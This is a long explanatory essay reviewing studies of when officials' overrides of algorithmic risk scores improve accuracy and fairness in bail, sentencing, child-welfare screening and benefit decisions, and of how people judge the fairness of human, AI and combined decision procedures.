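A judge who sets bail in Kentucky is supposed to consider only whether the defendant will return to court and obey the law. Sentencing has several purposes, and a risk score is relevant to only one of them. The others include punishing people in proportion to their guilt.

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. For nonviolent offenders, a low score led to a recommendation that the judge avoid jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper end of the recommended sentence range. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores affected sentences. Nonviolent offenders who scored just low enough for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences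 were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative to custody.

The clearest pattern in these departures concerned age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool weighs youth heavily. Courts have long been more lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame for what they do. A 20-year-old convicted of theft may therefore have a high score largely because of his age. A judge may agree with the tool about his risk but still reject its recommendation and be lenient because he is young.

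Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The table compares the results with how introducing the scores actually affected young defendants relative to older ones.

| Effect on young defendants relative to older ones | With judges' discretion | With strict adherence (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
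| Length of sentence | 12% longer | 53% longer |

The judges' overrides therefore spared young defendants most of the extra punishment that the scores would have caused. The simulation presumably leaves out some real-world effects. For example, prosecutors and defence lawyers might bargain over charges differently if they knew that judges would follow the score.

The overrides were less helpful to Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no effect on racial disparities statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in the length of Black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores seemed to influence judges most, both because Black defendants had higher scores and because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant who had the same score. The simulation suggests that strict adherence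 to the scores might also have increased racial disparities slightly.

The scores were supposed to let judges lock up fewer people without causing more crime. In practice, they changed which nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison but not how many, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One likely reason is that judges were lenient towards the young. Another is that crime is hard to predict. Even the researchers' attempt at a better score explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

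For sex offenders, the tool could only lengthen recommended sentences, yet the sentences judges imposed became shorter on average. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that low scores may have given judges an excuse for leniency that they previously lacked. Albright proposes the same mechanism for a different kind of decision in Kentucky.

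### Whether overrides make decisions more accurate

Virginia's judges were entitled to consider more than risk, so releasing someone who was likely to reoffend was not necessarily a mistake. Bail is a better setting for testing whether overrides improve accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested again before the case ends.

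The city's tool recommended detention for the highest-risk defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. They still paid attention to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk threshold where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

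To find out whether the overrides were right, the researchers had to solve the selective labels problem described earlier. They also had to avoid mistaking strictness for accuracy. A judge who releases only the ten safest defendants in a hundred will see little misconduct among them, even if her judgement about the other ninety is poor.

The researchers accounted for differences in strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of her defendants, for example, they asked whether those defendants commit more misconduct than the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have. The judge jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved.

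The estimate relies on how the court assigns cases. Defendants arrested at about the same time come before whichever judge is on duty, so judges see similar defendants on average. Some judges release nearly everyone with a score below a given level, and the misconduct rate among those people is close to what it would be if every judge released all defendants below that level. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, draw a line through the points and extend it to a 100% release rate. They repeat this for different score levels to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate they need.

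At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

Each judge's figure covers all her decisions, and a judge who does worse than the algorithm overall will still have made some good overrides. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that 90% of overrides were mistakes. Its plausible range is about 78% to 100%, and the range for the 69% figure is about 41% to 97%. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore stronger than the evidence that a tenth did better. Judges' results were fairly consistent over time, however, so the differences between them were not just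 luck.

The researchers also estimate that if judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the total amount of misconduct would have risen. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or got arrested. If they had released all 1,000, an estimated 147 would have done so.

By the same arithmetic, the judges may have chosen badly. The 170 defendants they detained would have added only 15 cases of misconduct if released, a rate of about 9%, which is lower than the rate among the people the judges let go. But if the 14.7% is too low by 2 points, which is within its margin of error, the rate among the detained would have been about 20%, and the judges would have detained a somewhat riskier group than they released.

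Judges might also look inaccurate because they cared about something other than the average amount of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis for violent crime alone, for missed court dates alone, and with each kind of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and found similar results. These analyses can't correct for the difference between arrests and crimes. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, a judge who allows for this may look less accurate than she is.

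### What the better judges did differently

The judges who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges, for similar-looking defendants and at similar risk scores, so the court could not have identified them from their override rates. Experience on the bench, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to do better than the algorithm.

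The difference in judges' accuracy seems to come from how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones gave more importance to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances. The less accurate judges also set money bail more often and put too much weight on facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

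They were also more likely to overreact to events. After a defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants without becoming more accurate, even though the earlier case was not evidence about the later ones.

About a third of the judges produced a smaller gap in release rates than the algorithm did between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so the court did not face a simple choice between accurate judges and fair ones. But a judge can have a smaller gap than the algorithm and still be unfair. Arnold and co-authors estimated from New York City data that a machine-learning algorithm would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct,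 even though race was not one of its inputs.

Defendants had little part in these decisions. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions. This may have made the judges less accurate, because they could have learned more about a defendant's finances or illness by asking him than by reading a form.

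### A trial in which the judge did better than the tool

The Dane County trial described earlier tested the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine risk factors. More than 40 counties use it, according to Albright. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that showing the judge the scores had little overall effect on bail decisions. They saw signs that it made decisions harsher for men with high scores and more lenient for women, but it had little effect on racial differences.

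Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it in every case would have made them less accurate. In their analysis, the tool also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

This result need not conflict with the finding that an algorithm does better than most judges, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and an algorithm ranked defendants when both released the same number. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as issued, with its own cutoff.

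A tool can rank people well and still give poor recommendations if its cutoff is wrong. Suppose 15 of 100 defendants would miss court. A tool ranks all 100 perfectly by risk but recommends cash bail for the riskiest 40, so it is wrong about 25 people. A judge who is much worse at assessing risk sets cash bail for 15 people, only 5 of whom would miss court. She is wrong about 10 people she sets bail for and 10 she doesn't, or 20 in total. She makes fewer mistakes than the tool, but a court that used the tool's ranking and set bail for only the riskiest 15 would make none.

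### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence about overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Before deciding, the worker sees a score that a tool calculates from public records about the family. For the highest scores, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to override the tool's recommendation.

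For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers unknowingly saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares those scores with the ones the tool should have given. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject it.

Albright describes a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which used cases where someone had added up the recommended sentence incorrectly. Recommendations that were too high or too low by mistake still affected the sentences judges gave. This is compatible with the finding about hotline workers, who may also have followed some faulty scores. They followed faulty scores less often than correct ones, which shows that they had another source of information.

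That source was probably the telephone call, in which the worker heard what the caller said had happened, while the tool relied on the family's records. If a caller describes a child with a broken arm and the score is very low, the worker has good reason to doubt the score. A judge who sees a wrongly calculated guideline sentence may have nothing to compare it with except her own sense of what is normal, which years of using the guidelines have helped to form.

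Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions at the same hotline. If the county had followed the tool alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the difference to 9 points. Workers said in interviews that they looked at the family's whole situation and made allowances for what the tool left out.

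A smaller gap isn't necessarily a better result, because workers may have closed the cases of some Black children who were in danger. They may also have spared other Black families needless investigations, if the tool gave those families high scores because they had more contact with public agencies. The gap alone doesn't show how many families there were of each kind.

### Why the results differ

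Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in what officials know. An override can improve accuracy only if the official has relevant information that the score leaves out, or sees that its information was used badly. The hotline workers had a fresh account of the incident. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city had notes about the defendant's charges, home and sometimes mental health, but only a few seem to have used them well. More information can make a decision worse if it includes misleading details, such as an out-of-state address that seems important but isn't.

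Judges and caseworkers also need feedback to learn which of their overrides were mistakes. A bail judge finds out only what happened with the people she released, and the failures she hears about are likely to be the dramatic ones. This limited feedback could explain why experience did not make judges more accurate. Hotline workers have a similar difficulty with reports they decide not to pursue. But when the county investigates, somebody visits the family, and the worker can in principle find out whether the concern was justified.

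A judge who follows a recommendation to release also has some protection from blame, but one who rejects a recommendation to detain is exposed to it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill. Critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. But judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, which they would rarely have done if blame were all that mattered. They may have thought the tool's cutoff was too strict, or that the law's preference for release protected them well enough.

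These pressures make it hard to write a general rule about overrides. If the mid-Atlantic city had banned them, it would probably have reduced misconduct at the same release rate, but it would have lost the benefit of its best judges' overrides. It could not have exempted only those judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which facts to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. A similar ban in Virginia would have sent more young people to prison, and one at the Allegheny hotline would have forced workers to act on faulty scores.

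It is uncertain how far these findings apply to newer systems. A language model could read the caller's account or the notes on a defendant's health, so officials would have less information that the system lacks and fewer good reasons to override it. It could also misread them in ways that are harder to notice than a mistake in a list of twelve questions. Ben-Michael and colleagues had a language model make bail decisions for the defendants in the Dane County trial, and its decisions were less accurate than the judge's. But the test used past cases and replaced the judge with the model, so it did not show what a judge would do with the model's advice.

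## Why human control could make a decision process fairer

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could overrule the risk tool and often did, but defendants had almost no influence on the result. Anyone who believes that human control makes a decision fairer to the person affected has to explain how an official's power over the software helps that person.

### The parties' control

The psychologists John Thibaut and Laurens Walker introduced the terms process control and decision control in their book *Procedural Justice* (1975). Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* describes process control as the control that parties to a dispute might have over the evidence, and decision control as the control they might have over the decision. Neither term covers a judge's freedom to ignore a risk score, because the judge is not a party to the dispute.

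Two neighbours who take a boundary dispute to a mediator keep decision control, because either can refuse the settlement. If they go to court, they give up decision control but keep some process control, because they can still choose which witnesses to call and what to argue. Thibaut and Walker's first study, as Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) describe it, compared two procedures in which a judge could impose a resolution, so decision control could not explain any difference in how fair the procedures seemed. Tyler reports that later studies found process control mattered more to people than decision control, or even that only process control mattered.

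This is encouraging for benefits offices and courts, which cannot let people decide their own cases but can let them present evidence. However, this doesn't mean that a person has to receive the evidence. A well-designed web form could give claimants more process control than an officer they can't reach by telephone.

### When an official's authority helps

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it.

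An intervention like this can fail at several points. Suppose 100 claimants each have information that would save their award. Sixty get it to an officer, who considers it properly in half of those cases. The rules let him act on it in two-thirds of those 30 cases, so 20 claimants keep their money. If the council gave him complete freedom to overrule the software, 30 would keep it. If it left his powers unchanged but made sure he heard from all 100 claimants, about 33 would.

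The fact also has to be legally relevant. Huq points out that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, as with a numerical speed limit but not an instruction to drive reasonably. Mrs Doyle's housing benefit depends on who lives in her flat, so her son's departure counts. Her heating bills don't, however sympathetic Pritchard may be. Huq concludes that human review will often add nothing when the rules fix the relevant facts in this way. That seems right for facts the rule ignores, but officials still need to get the listed facts right. Mrs Doyle is asking the council to apply the existing rule to the people who actually live in her flat.

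### Speaking after the decision

In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), the experimenter set students a target for a piece of work. Some students gave their views before the target was set, others could give them only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and the rest had no say. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late thought it fairer than those with no say did.

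According to the instrumental account, people value voice because it may get them a better result. This explains why the students preferred to speak before the decision, but not why speaking afterwards was better than not speaking at all.

According to the relational account, people see an authority's treatment of them as a sign of whether it regards them as full members of the group, and they care about this for its own sake. Lind and colleagues call this status recognition. They also mention neutrality, the belief that the authority bases its decisions on a full, open and accurate assessment of the facts. The relational and instrumental accounts are compatible, and most people probably want both a better result and some respect. However, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) found that job seekers did not value an appeal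 more when the hiring system made more mistakes, which a purely instrumental account has trouble explaining.

MacCoun worried that if people feel better after speaking too late to change a decision, an authority can win their goodwill without giving them any influence. For example, a council could let software cut awards and employ a kind, patient officer who takes calls from claimants but cannot restore any award. Many callers would probably think better of the council.

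Whether this is objectionable depends partly on what the council tells callers. If it says plainly that the officer can only record complaints, nobody has misled them, and the complaints may help later claimants. But if callers believe the officer is reconsidering their case, the council is gaining their trust under false pretences.

To test whether the calls were a sham, it would be better to count how often the award changed when a caller gave the officer a decisive fact than to rely on the overall rate of changed decisions. A low overall rate would not prove that the calls were a sham, because the original decisions may have been right.

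### Leventhal's six criteria

Voice is only one part of a fair procedure. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal (1980) proposed six criteria that people might use to judge a procedure's fairness. The table gives Tyler's definition of each criterion and examples of how an officer's control over software could help or harm it.

| Criterion | Meaning | How human control can help | How human control can harm |
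|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | An officer notices that the software treats two identical households differently | Two officers decide identical claims differently |
| Bias suppression | Preventing favouritism and other outside bias | An officer sees that a score penalises one group unfairly | An officer acts on a prejudice of his own |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | An officer knows a fact that the data leave out | An officer rejects good advice on a hunch |
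| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or mistaken decisions | An officer reverses a wrongful cut | An officer defends a mistake because he approved it |
| Representativeness | Involvement of the people affected | An officer asks the claimant for her side | The council treats the officer's involvement as a substitute for hers |
| Ethicality | Respect for general standards of fairness and morality | An officer refuses to carry out a cruel result | An officer bullies claimants or pries into their lives |

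Human control is more likely to damage consistency than any of the other criteria. Huq gives the example of the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow them, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

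Tyler cites an argument that judges can fit sentences to individual defendants only if they are free to give very different sentences for the same crime. This argument justifies different sentences only when the defendants differ in relevant ways. If two people with the same record and circumstances get different sentences because one judge is stricter, the difference does not come from fitting sentences to defendants. Huq doubts that the increase after 2005 has a benign explanation.

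It is unclear how much people notice inconsistency. Four earlier studies found that consistency was the most important of Leventhal's criteria to people affected by decisions. Tyler then interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and found that seven issues each contributed to their judgements of fairness: whether the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the opportunity to state one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and bias. Consistency was not one of them. People who have been to court once may have no other case to compare theirs with. A council therefore can't rely on claimants to tell it that its officers disagree, and should check by giving several officers the same claims.

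Human control can help most with correctability and representativeness, but only if claimants can reach the official. Hoeppner and Samek (2024) note in *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that fairness in administrative law mostly consists of a right to a fair hearing and a rule against bias. These requirements are in tension when a human decides, because an attentive officer improves the hearing but also brings his own sympathies and dislikes to it.

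### Treating someone as an individual

Some people would accept less consistency because they think justice requires attention to the particular person. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice. Such algorithms get their authority from patterns in a population, whereas the law's account of a person has historically been credible because it was based on carefully evaluating that person.

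Suppose that in 90% of households like Mrs Doyle's, where the bank still lists a grown-up son at his parent's address, the son does live there. The software assumes that he lives there in every such household, so it is wrong about one in ten. Mrs Doyle can reasonably complain that the council has cut her income because of what is usually true of other people's sons.

However, people generalise too. When Pritchard sees the tenancy agreement, he relies on the generalisation that people who sign a lease elsewhere usually move out. That may be true 99% of the time, which makes it better than the software's generalisation, but on a bad day he might use a much worse one, such as that claimants who sound nervous are lying. *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022) describes the "algorithms" implicit in human decision-making across government as arguably more complex and more open to abuse than digital ones.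 If the software had the tenancy agreement, it might handle it as well as Pritchard does.

I think a narrower version of the argument from individual justice still holds, which is that decision-makers should be open to evidence nobody planned for. Pritchard can ask Mrs Doyle whether there is anything else he should know. A scoring program uses only the information its designers chose to include. Huq would reply that if the program leaves out something relevant, the council should add it for everyone's benefit. That works for common circumstances, such as out-of-date bank addresses. It is less practical for a circumstance that arises once in 10,000 claims, because the council would have too few examples to train the software on and might not know about it until a claimant mentioned it.

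### Dignity

Another argument is that losing one's home or liberty is degrading if no person has thought about the case. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They criticise the common claim that human judgement is so flawed that using machines to supplement or replace it must be an improvement, because this claim overlooks those considerations.

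Huq doubts that human decisions are more dignified than machine ones. In busy courts and welfare offices, a powerful stranger may rank people in a hurry, discuss their failings, and take a dislike to them. Impersonal software could spare them this. If Mrs Doyle's son left after a violent argument, she might prefer updating his address on a website to explaining his departure to Pritchard. Huq also suspects that the wish for a human comes partly from habit, and that the next generation may find machine decisions ordinary.

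He also complains that "dignity" is too vague to settle the matter, citing a survey that found five uses of the word in Supreme Court opinions. This is fair, but one definite thing people seem to mean by it is a person's interest in being able to answer an accusation. A claimant whom the council suspects of hiding a lodger has been accused of dishonesty, and she could answer in writing, without meeting anyone. Others will want to talk to a person, and a council that cares about dignity could let claimants choose.

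Some people want a human decision-maker because they hope for mercy. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it and it can't support a right to a human decision. This is correct as a point about rights, but a society could still be worse off if it removed the people who could show mercy.

### Reasons, and someone to answer for them

When an official explains a decision, the person affected can check and dispute the explanation. Writing the explanation may also make the official notice that it is weak. Both benefits depend on the official having actually reasoned about the case.

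AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a Nevada plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which aims to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The system would read hearing transcripts and documents, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and, if they agreed, sign it and issue the decision. If they disagreed, they would revise it, and the state agency would investigate the discrepancy.

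Five minutes may not be long enough to read the transcript. A claimant could receive two pages of clear reasons that the referee who signed them had never thought of. The investigations might help the agency improve the system, but they also make disagreeing more work for a referee than signing.

Sceptics can argue that the demand for reasons is too strong. Huq points out that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. If officials had to justify everything fully, government would hardly function. He also denies that machine decisions lack grounds. A points table like Kentucky's lets a defendant see exactly what counted against him and check the total. A judge, by contrast, could detain him because she disliked his manner and record a more respectable reason. The claimant needs the actual ground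 for the decision, and a human signature doesn't guarantee that she will get it.

Human control could also make a process fairer by making someone answerable for its decisions. A person can be made to justify a decision, apologise for it and put it right, whereas it makes no sense to demand an apology from a scoring program. But the official who signs may be the wrong person to blame. If Pritchard has four seconds for each claim, holding him responsible for the wrongful cuts protects the managers who set his workload and bought the software. The council could instead answer for its software as a manufacturer answers for a faulty kettle, without having an employee approve each decision.

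The kettle comparison leaves out a claimant's need for someone she can reach who can explain her case. A named officer who handles disputes could meet that need. Answerability is therefore a good reason for the council to provide a person claimants can contact, but a weaker reason to have someone press "Confirm" on every claim.

### Huq's case for better machines

Many governments have endorsed a right to have a person review important decisions made by AI. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. Huq argues that none of the usual justifications supports a general right of this kind. He considers how many mistakes the whole system makes, and believes that human review will often increase that number.

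Huq argues that the state could not avoid this by offering review only to people who lose. He imagines a second claimant, Elizabeth Taylor, who was correctly refused. She can appeal as easily as Catherine, and an official can't readily tell which of them is honest. People with money, education or confidence are more likely to appeal, whether or not they are in the right. If Elizabeth wins, she gets money that could have gone to someone in need.

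Huq also worries that reviewing individual appeals takes time away from testing the software, and that correcting mistakes one at a time may delay a repair that would help everybody. Preferring human judgement can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Flint, Michigan. In 2018 the city gave in to public pressure and stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. People then chose where to dig, and found far fewer bad pipes. The example is only about accuracy, however, because the decisions concerned pipes rather than people who could give evidence in their own cases.

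Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public may come to prefer AI for some decisions.

An accurate, consistent program with a good appeals process could well treat people more fairly than a tired official. It would apply the same rule to everyone, show each claimant the records it used, and delay any cut in benefits until she had a chance to reply. This is mainly a reason not to have officials approve each decision. It is a much weaker reason to remove them from the process entirely, because somebody or something still has to decide appeals. If an official does, the process still includes human control, but at a later stage. If software does, it would need to understand facts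 that the original program did not allow for.

Huq's argument seems weaker for false records than for predictions. Most of his evidence that overrides add errors comes from criminal justice, where officials were predicting who would reoffend. Nobody can check such a prediction when it is made, but an officer can check whether Mrs Doyle's son has a lease on another flat. In Allegheny County, child-welfare workers did resist many faulty scores.

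Correcting individual cases can also help repair the system. If thirty claimants report the same mistake about bank addresses, the council learns that its data has a problem. Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose problems, but he gives this benefit little weight.

He also argues that a mistake is not in itself a wrong, since criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. But those courts also hear appeals. Catherine Taylor could accept that any large system will make mistakes and still object to one that gives her no way to correct a false record about herself.

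### A thousand claims

In a hypothetical case, a council's software assesses 1,000 housing-benefit claims and recommends 200 cuts. Of these, 180 are right and 20 are wrong because of false records. The software also fails to recommend 40 cuts that it should have. If the council follows every recommendation, it makes 60 mistakes.

Now the council has officers phone all 200 people facing a cut and lets them override any recommendation for any reason. The officers correct 15 of the 20 false records. They also believe 25 people whose stories are untrue and, on a hunch, cut five awards that the software had rightly left alone. Wrongful cuts fall from 20 to 10, but total mistakes rise to 75.

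The council could instead write to the 200 claimants, show them the record behind the proposed cut, and restore the award if they send proof that the record is wrong. Many people ignore official letters, so this corrects only eight cases, and two people succeed with false documents. Alternatively, officers could ring everyone and help them find proof, but could not change any decision without it. This corrects 12 cases and accepts four false claims.

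| Arrangement | Wrongful cuts | Undeserved awards | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Calls, with overrides for any reason | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Letters, with corrections on proof | 12 | 42 | 54 |
| Calls, with corrections on proof | 8 | 44 | 52 |

Someone who counts mistakes as Huq does would reject the unrestricted overrides but would probably accept one of the arrangements that require proof, at least until the council repaired its address data. If all 20 false records came from banks, the council could avoid every wrongful cut by no longer using bank addresses, although it would miss some sons who do live at home.

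The unrestricted overrides prevent ten wrongful cuts but add 25 undeserved awards, so they improve on the software alone if a wrongful cut is more than two and a half times as bad as an undeserved award. That ratio doesn't seem excessive for people living on housing benefit. But calls in which claimants can correct records with proof produce fewer mistakes of both kinds, so this is an argument for allowing those corrections rather than unrestricted overrides.

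On the instrumental account, claimants should like the unrestricted overrides best, because speaking to an officer changed the result for 40 of them, compared with only 16 when officers required proof. But 25 of those 40 were not entitled to the money, so claimants' influence is a poor measure of the procedure's fairness. On the relational account, calls of either kind are better than letters, since even the 180 people who rightly face a cut would have a chance to speak to someone who listened. They would not really have that chance if officers had been told to keep each call under a minute.

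The view that justice requires individual attention applies most clearly to three claimants who were telling the truth but had no documents to prove it. Officers believed them when they were free to, and under a strict requirement of proof each claimant would lose part of their income. Anyone who holds this view should be equally troubled by the five people who lost money because of a hunch. The council could let officers accept a credible explanation in place of documents if a second officer agreed and they recorded why, though officers would then accept some more untrue stories.

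Concern for claimants' dignity is a reason to let them choose between writing and talking. The requirement to give reasons rules out using the software alone if its letters do not disclose the address record, and is also a reason against letting officers override it without explaining why. Answerability requires that claimants can reach an officer who can restore an award, and that the council accepts responsibility for the software's mistakes as well as the officer's.

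The time the calls take matters on all of these views. At fifteen minutes each, 200 calls would take 50 hours, and when proof is required they correct only four more wrongful cuts than letters do. The council could save much of that time by writing to everyone first and calling only those who don't reply. If 80 people answered the letter, the remaining calls would take 30 hours, and officers would spend that time on the claimants a purely written appeal is most likely to miss.

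## Whether the people being judged find human control fairer

Researchers have asked several thousand people how fair they find decisions made by a person, an AI or both, in settings that include courts, banks, schools and employers, and the answers conflict. In some experiments, people thought a decision was fairer if a person worked with the AI. In one, adding a person made no difference, and in another, people rated the combination less fair than either a person or an AI alone.

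### Four levels of human involvement

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) recruited 1,598 Americans online and described to each one a single decision procedure applied in three settings: police predicting where violent crime was likely, a school choosing students, and an immigration office placing refugees where they might find work. In one version, an official analysed the facts and decided without a computer. In another, a computer did both, and nobody could override it. In the remaining versions, the official received a computer's prediction and made the final decision. An official with high involvement always made a separate analysis before deciding, while one with low involvement usually relied on the prediction alone and analysed the facts only in some cases.

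The table gives average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Setting | Official alone | Official with computer, high involvement | Official with computer, low involvement | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All three | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

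High involvement had the highest average in every setting and the computer alone had the lowest. The overall gap between them was 0.56 points, a little over a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped a good deal. Even the computer alone scored above the midpoint of 4.

The low-involvement official works rather like Pritchard on the morning he had sixty claims, yet people rated that procedure about as fair as one run entirely by an official. The difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, but this doesn't prove that people see the two as equal, because groups of about 400 are too small to reliably detect differences much below 0.3. People rated low involvement 0.36 below high involvement, so they did care how much the official did.

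Fairness ratings also depended on who the official was. A police officer deciding alone was rated no fairer than the computer. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think this may reflect distrust of the police after repeated abuses. They mention an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force had few Black officers.

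Participants expected the high-involvement procedure to be the most accurate, which explains much of why they rated it fairer than an official alone. Expected accuracy does not explain the computer's low fairness rating, because they expected the computer to be about as accurate as the official. However, they rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have judged a procedure accurate because they had just called it fair.

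### A rejected loan and an illegal holiday let

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from human involvement. The researchers asked 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused. In some versions, an algorithm made every decision. In others, a bank employee checked the decisions in which the algorithm had low confidence. The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could contest the refusal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

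Participants answered seven questions about how fair the procedure was, and their average answers were almost the same with or without the employee. A Bayesian analysis gave evidence that the employee had no effect, since the data were about seven times as likely under that hypothesis as under the alternative the researchers tested. The right to contest the refusal had a clear effect, accounting for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

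Participants could not tell whether the employee had looked at Kim's application, since the algorithm might have been confident about it. That could explain why the employee's role did not detectably improve the bank's fairness ratings. But Yurrita and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment in which a person supervised every decision, and that made no detectable difference to fairness ratings either.

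An average of no effect may also hide disagreement among participants. When asked what would make the loan process fairer, 75 of 267 participants wanted more human involvement, including some whose version already had the employee. Others liked the algorithm because it was fast (47 people) or removed human biases (39). Adding the employee slightly lowered ratings of the procedure's consistency and freedom from bias, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

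The 2025 paper's result was much more favourable to human involvement. Its scenario was a city looking for homes that owners let illegally to tourists. In one version, an AI system assessed a reported address and its output triggered a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the address, and a civil servant evaluated the case and decided whether to send the letter. The 223 participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (whether it means well) and integrity (whether it acts on sound principles).

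The combination of AI and civil servant scored higher on ability, benevolence and integrity than AI alone. Whether a civil servant took part accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 18% for benevolence and 24% for integrity. These are large effects for this kind of research, although the researchers had not planned to test the effect on integrity. People also rated the process with the civil servant 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

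On a scale from −3 to 3, they still rated the city's benevolence negatively on average, at −1.68 for the AI alone and −0.49 with the civil servant. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may have found a warning letter too harsh, or resented being unable to switch to a different government.

### Whether a combination is worse than a person alone

The loan and holiday-let experiments did not include a person deciding without AI, so they could not show whether adding AI to a human process makes it seem less fair. *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) compared a human, an AI and a combination of the two in ethically sensitive decisions. The 224 participants rated the combination lowest for procedural justice. Explanations partly improved the ratings of all three, but the combination was still rated lowest.

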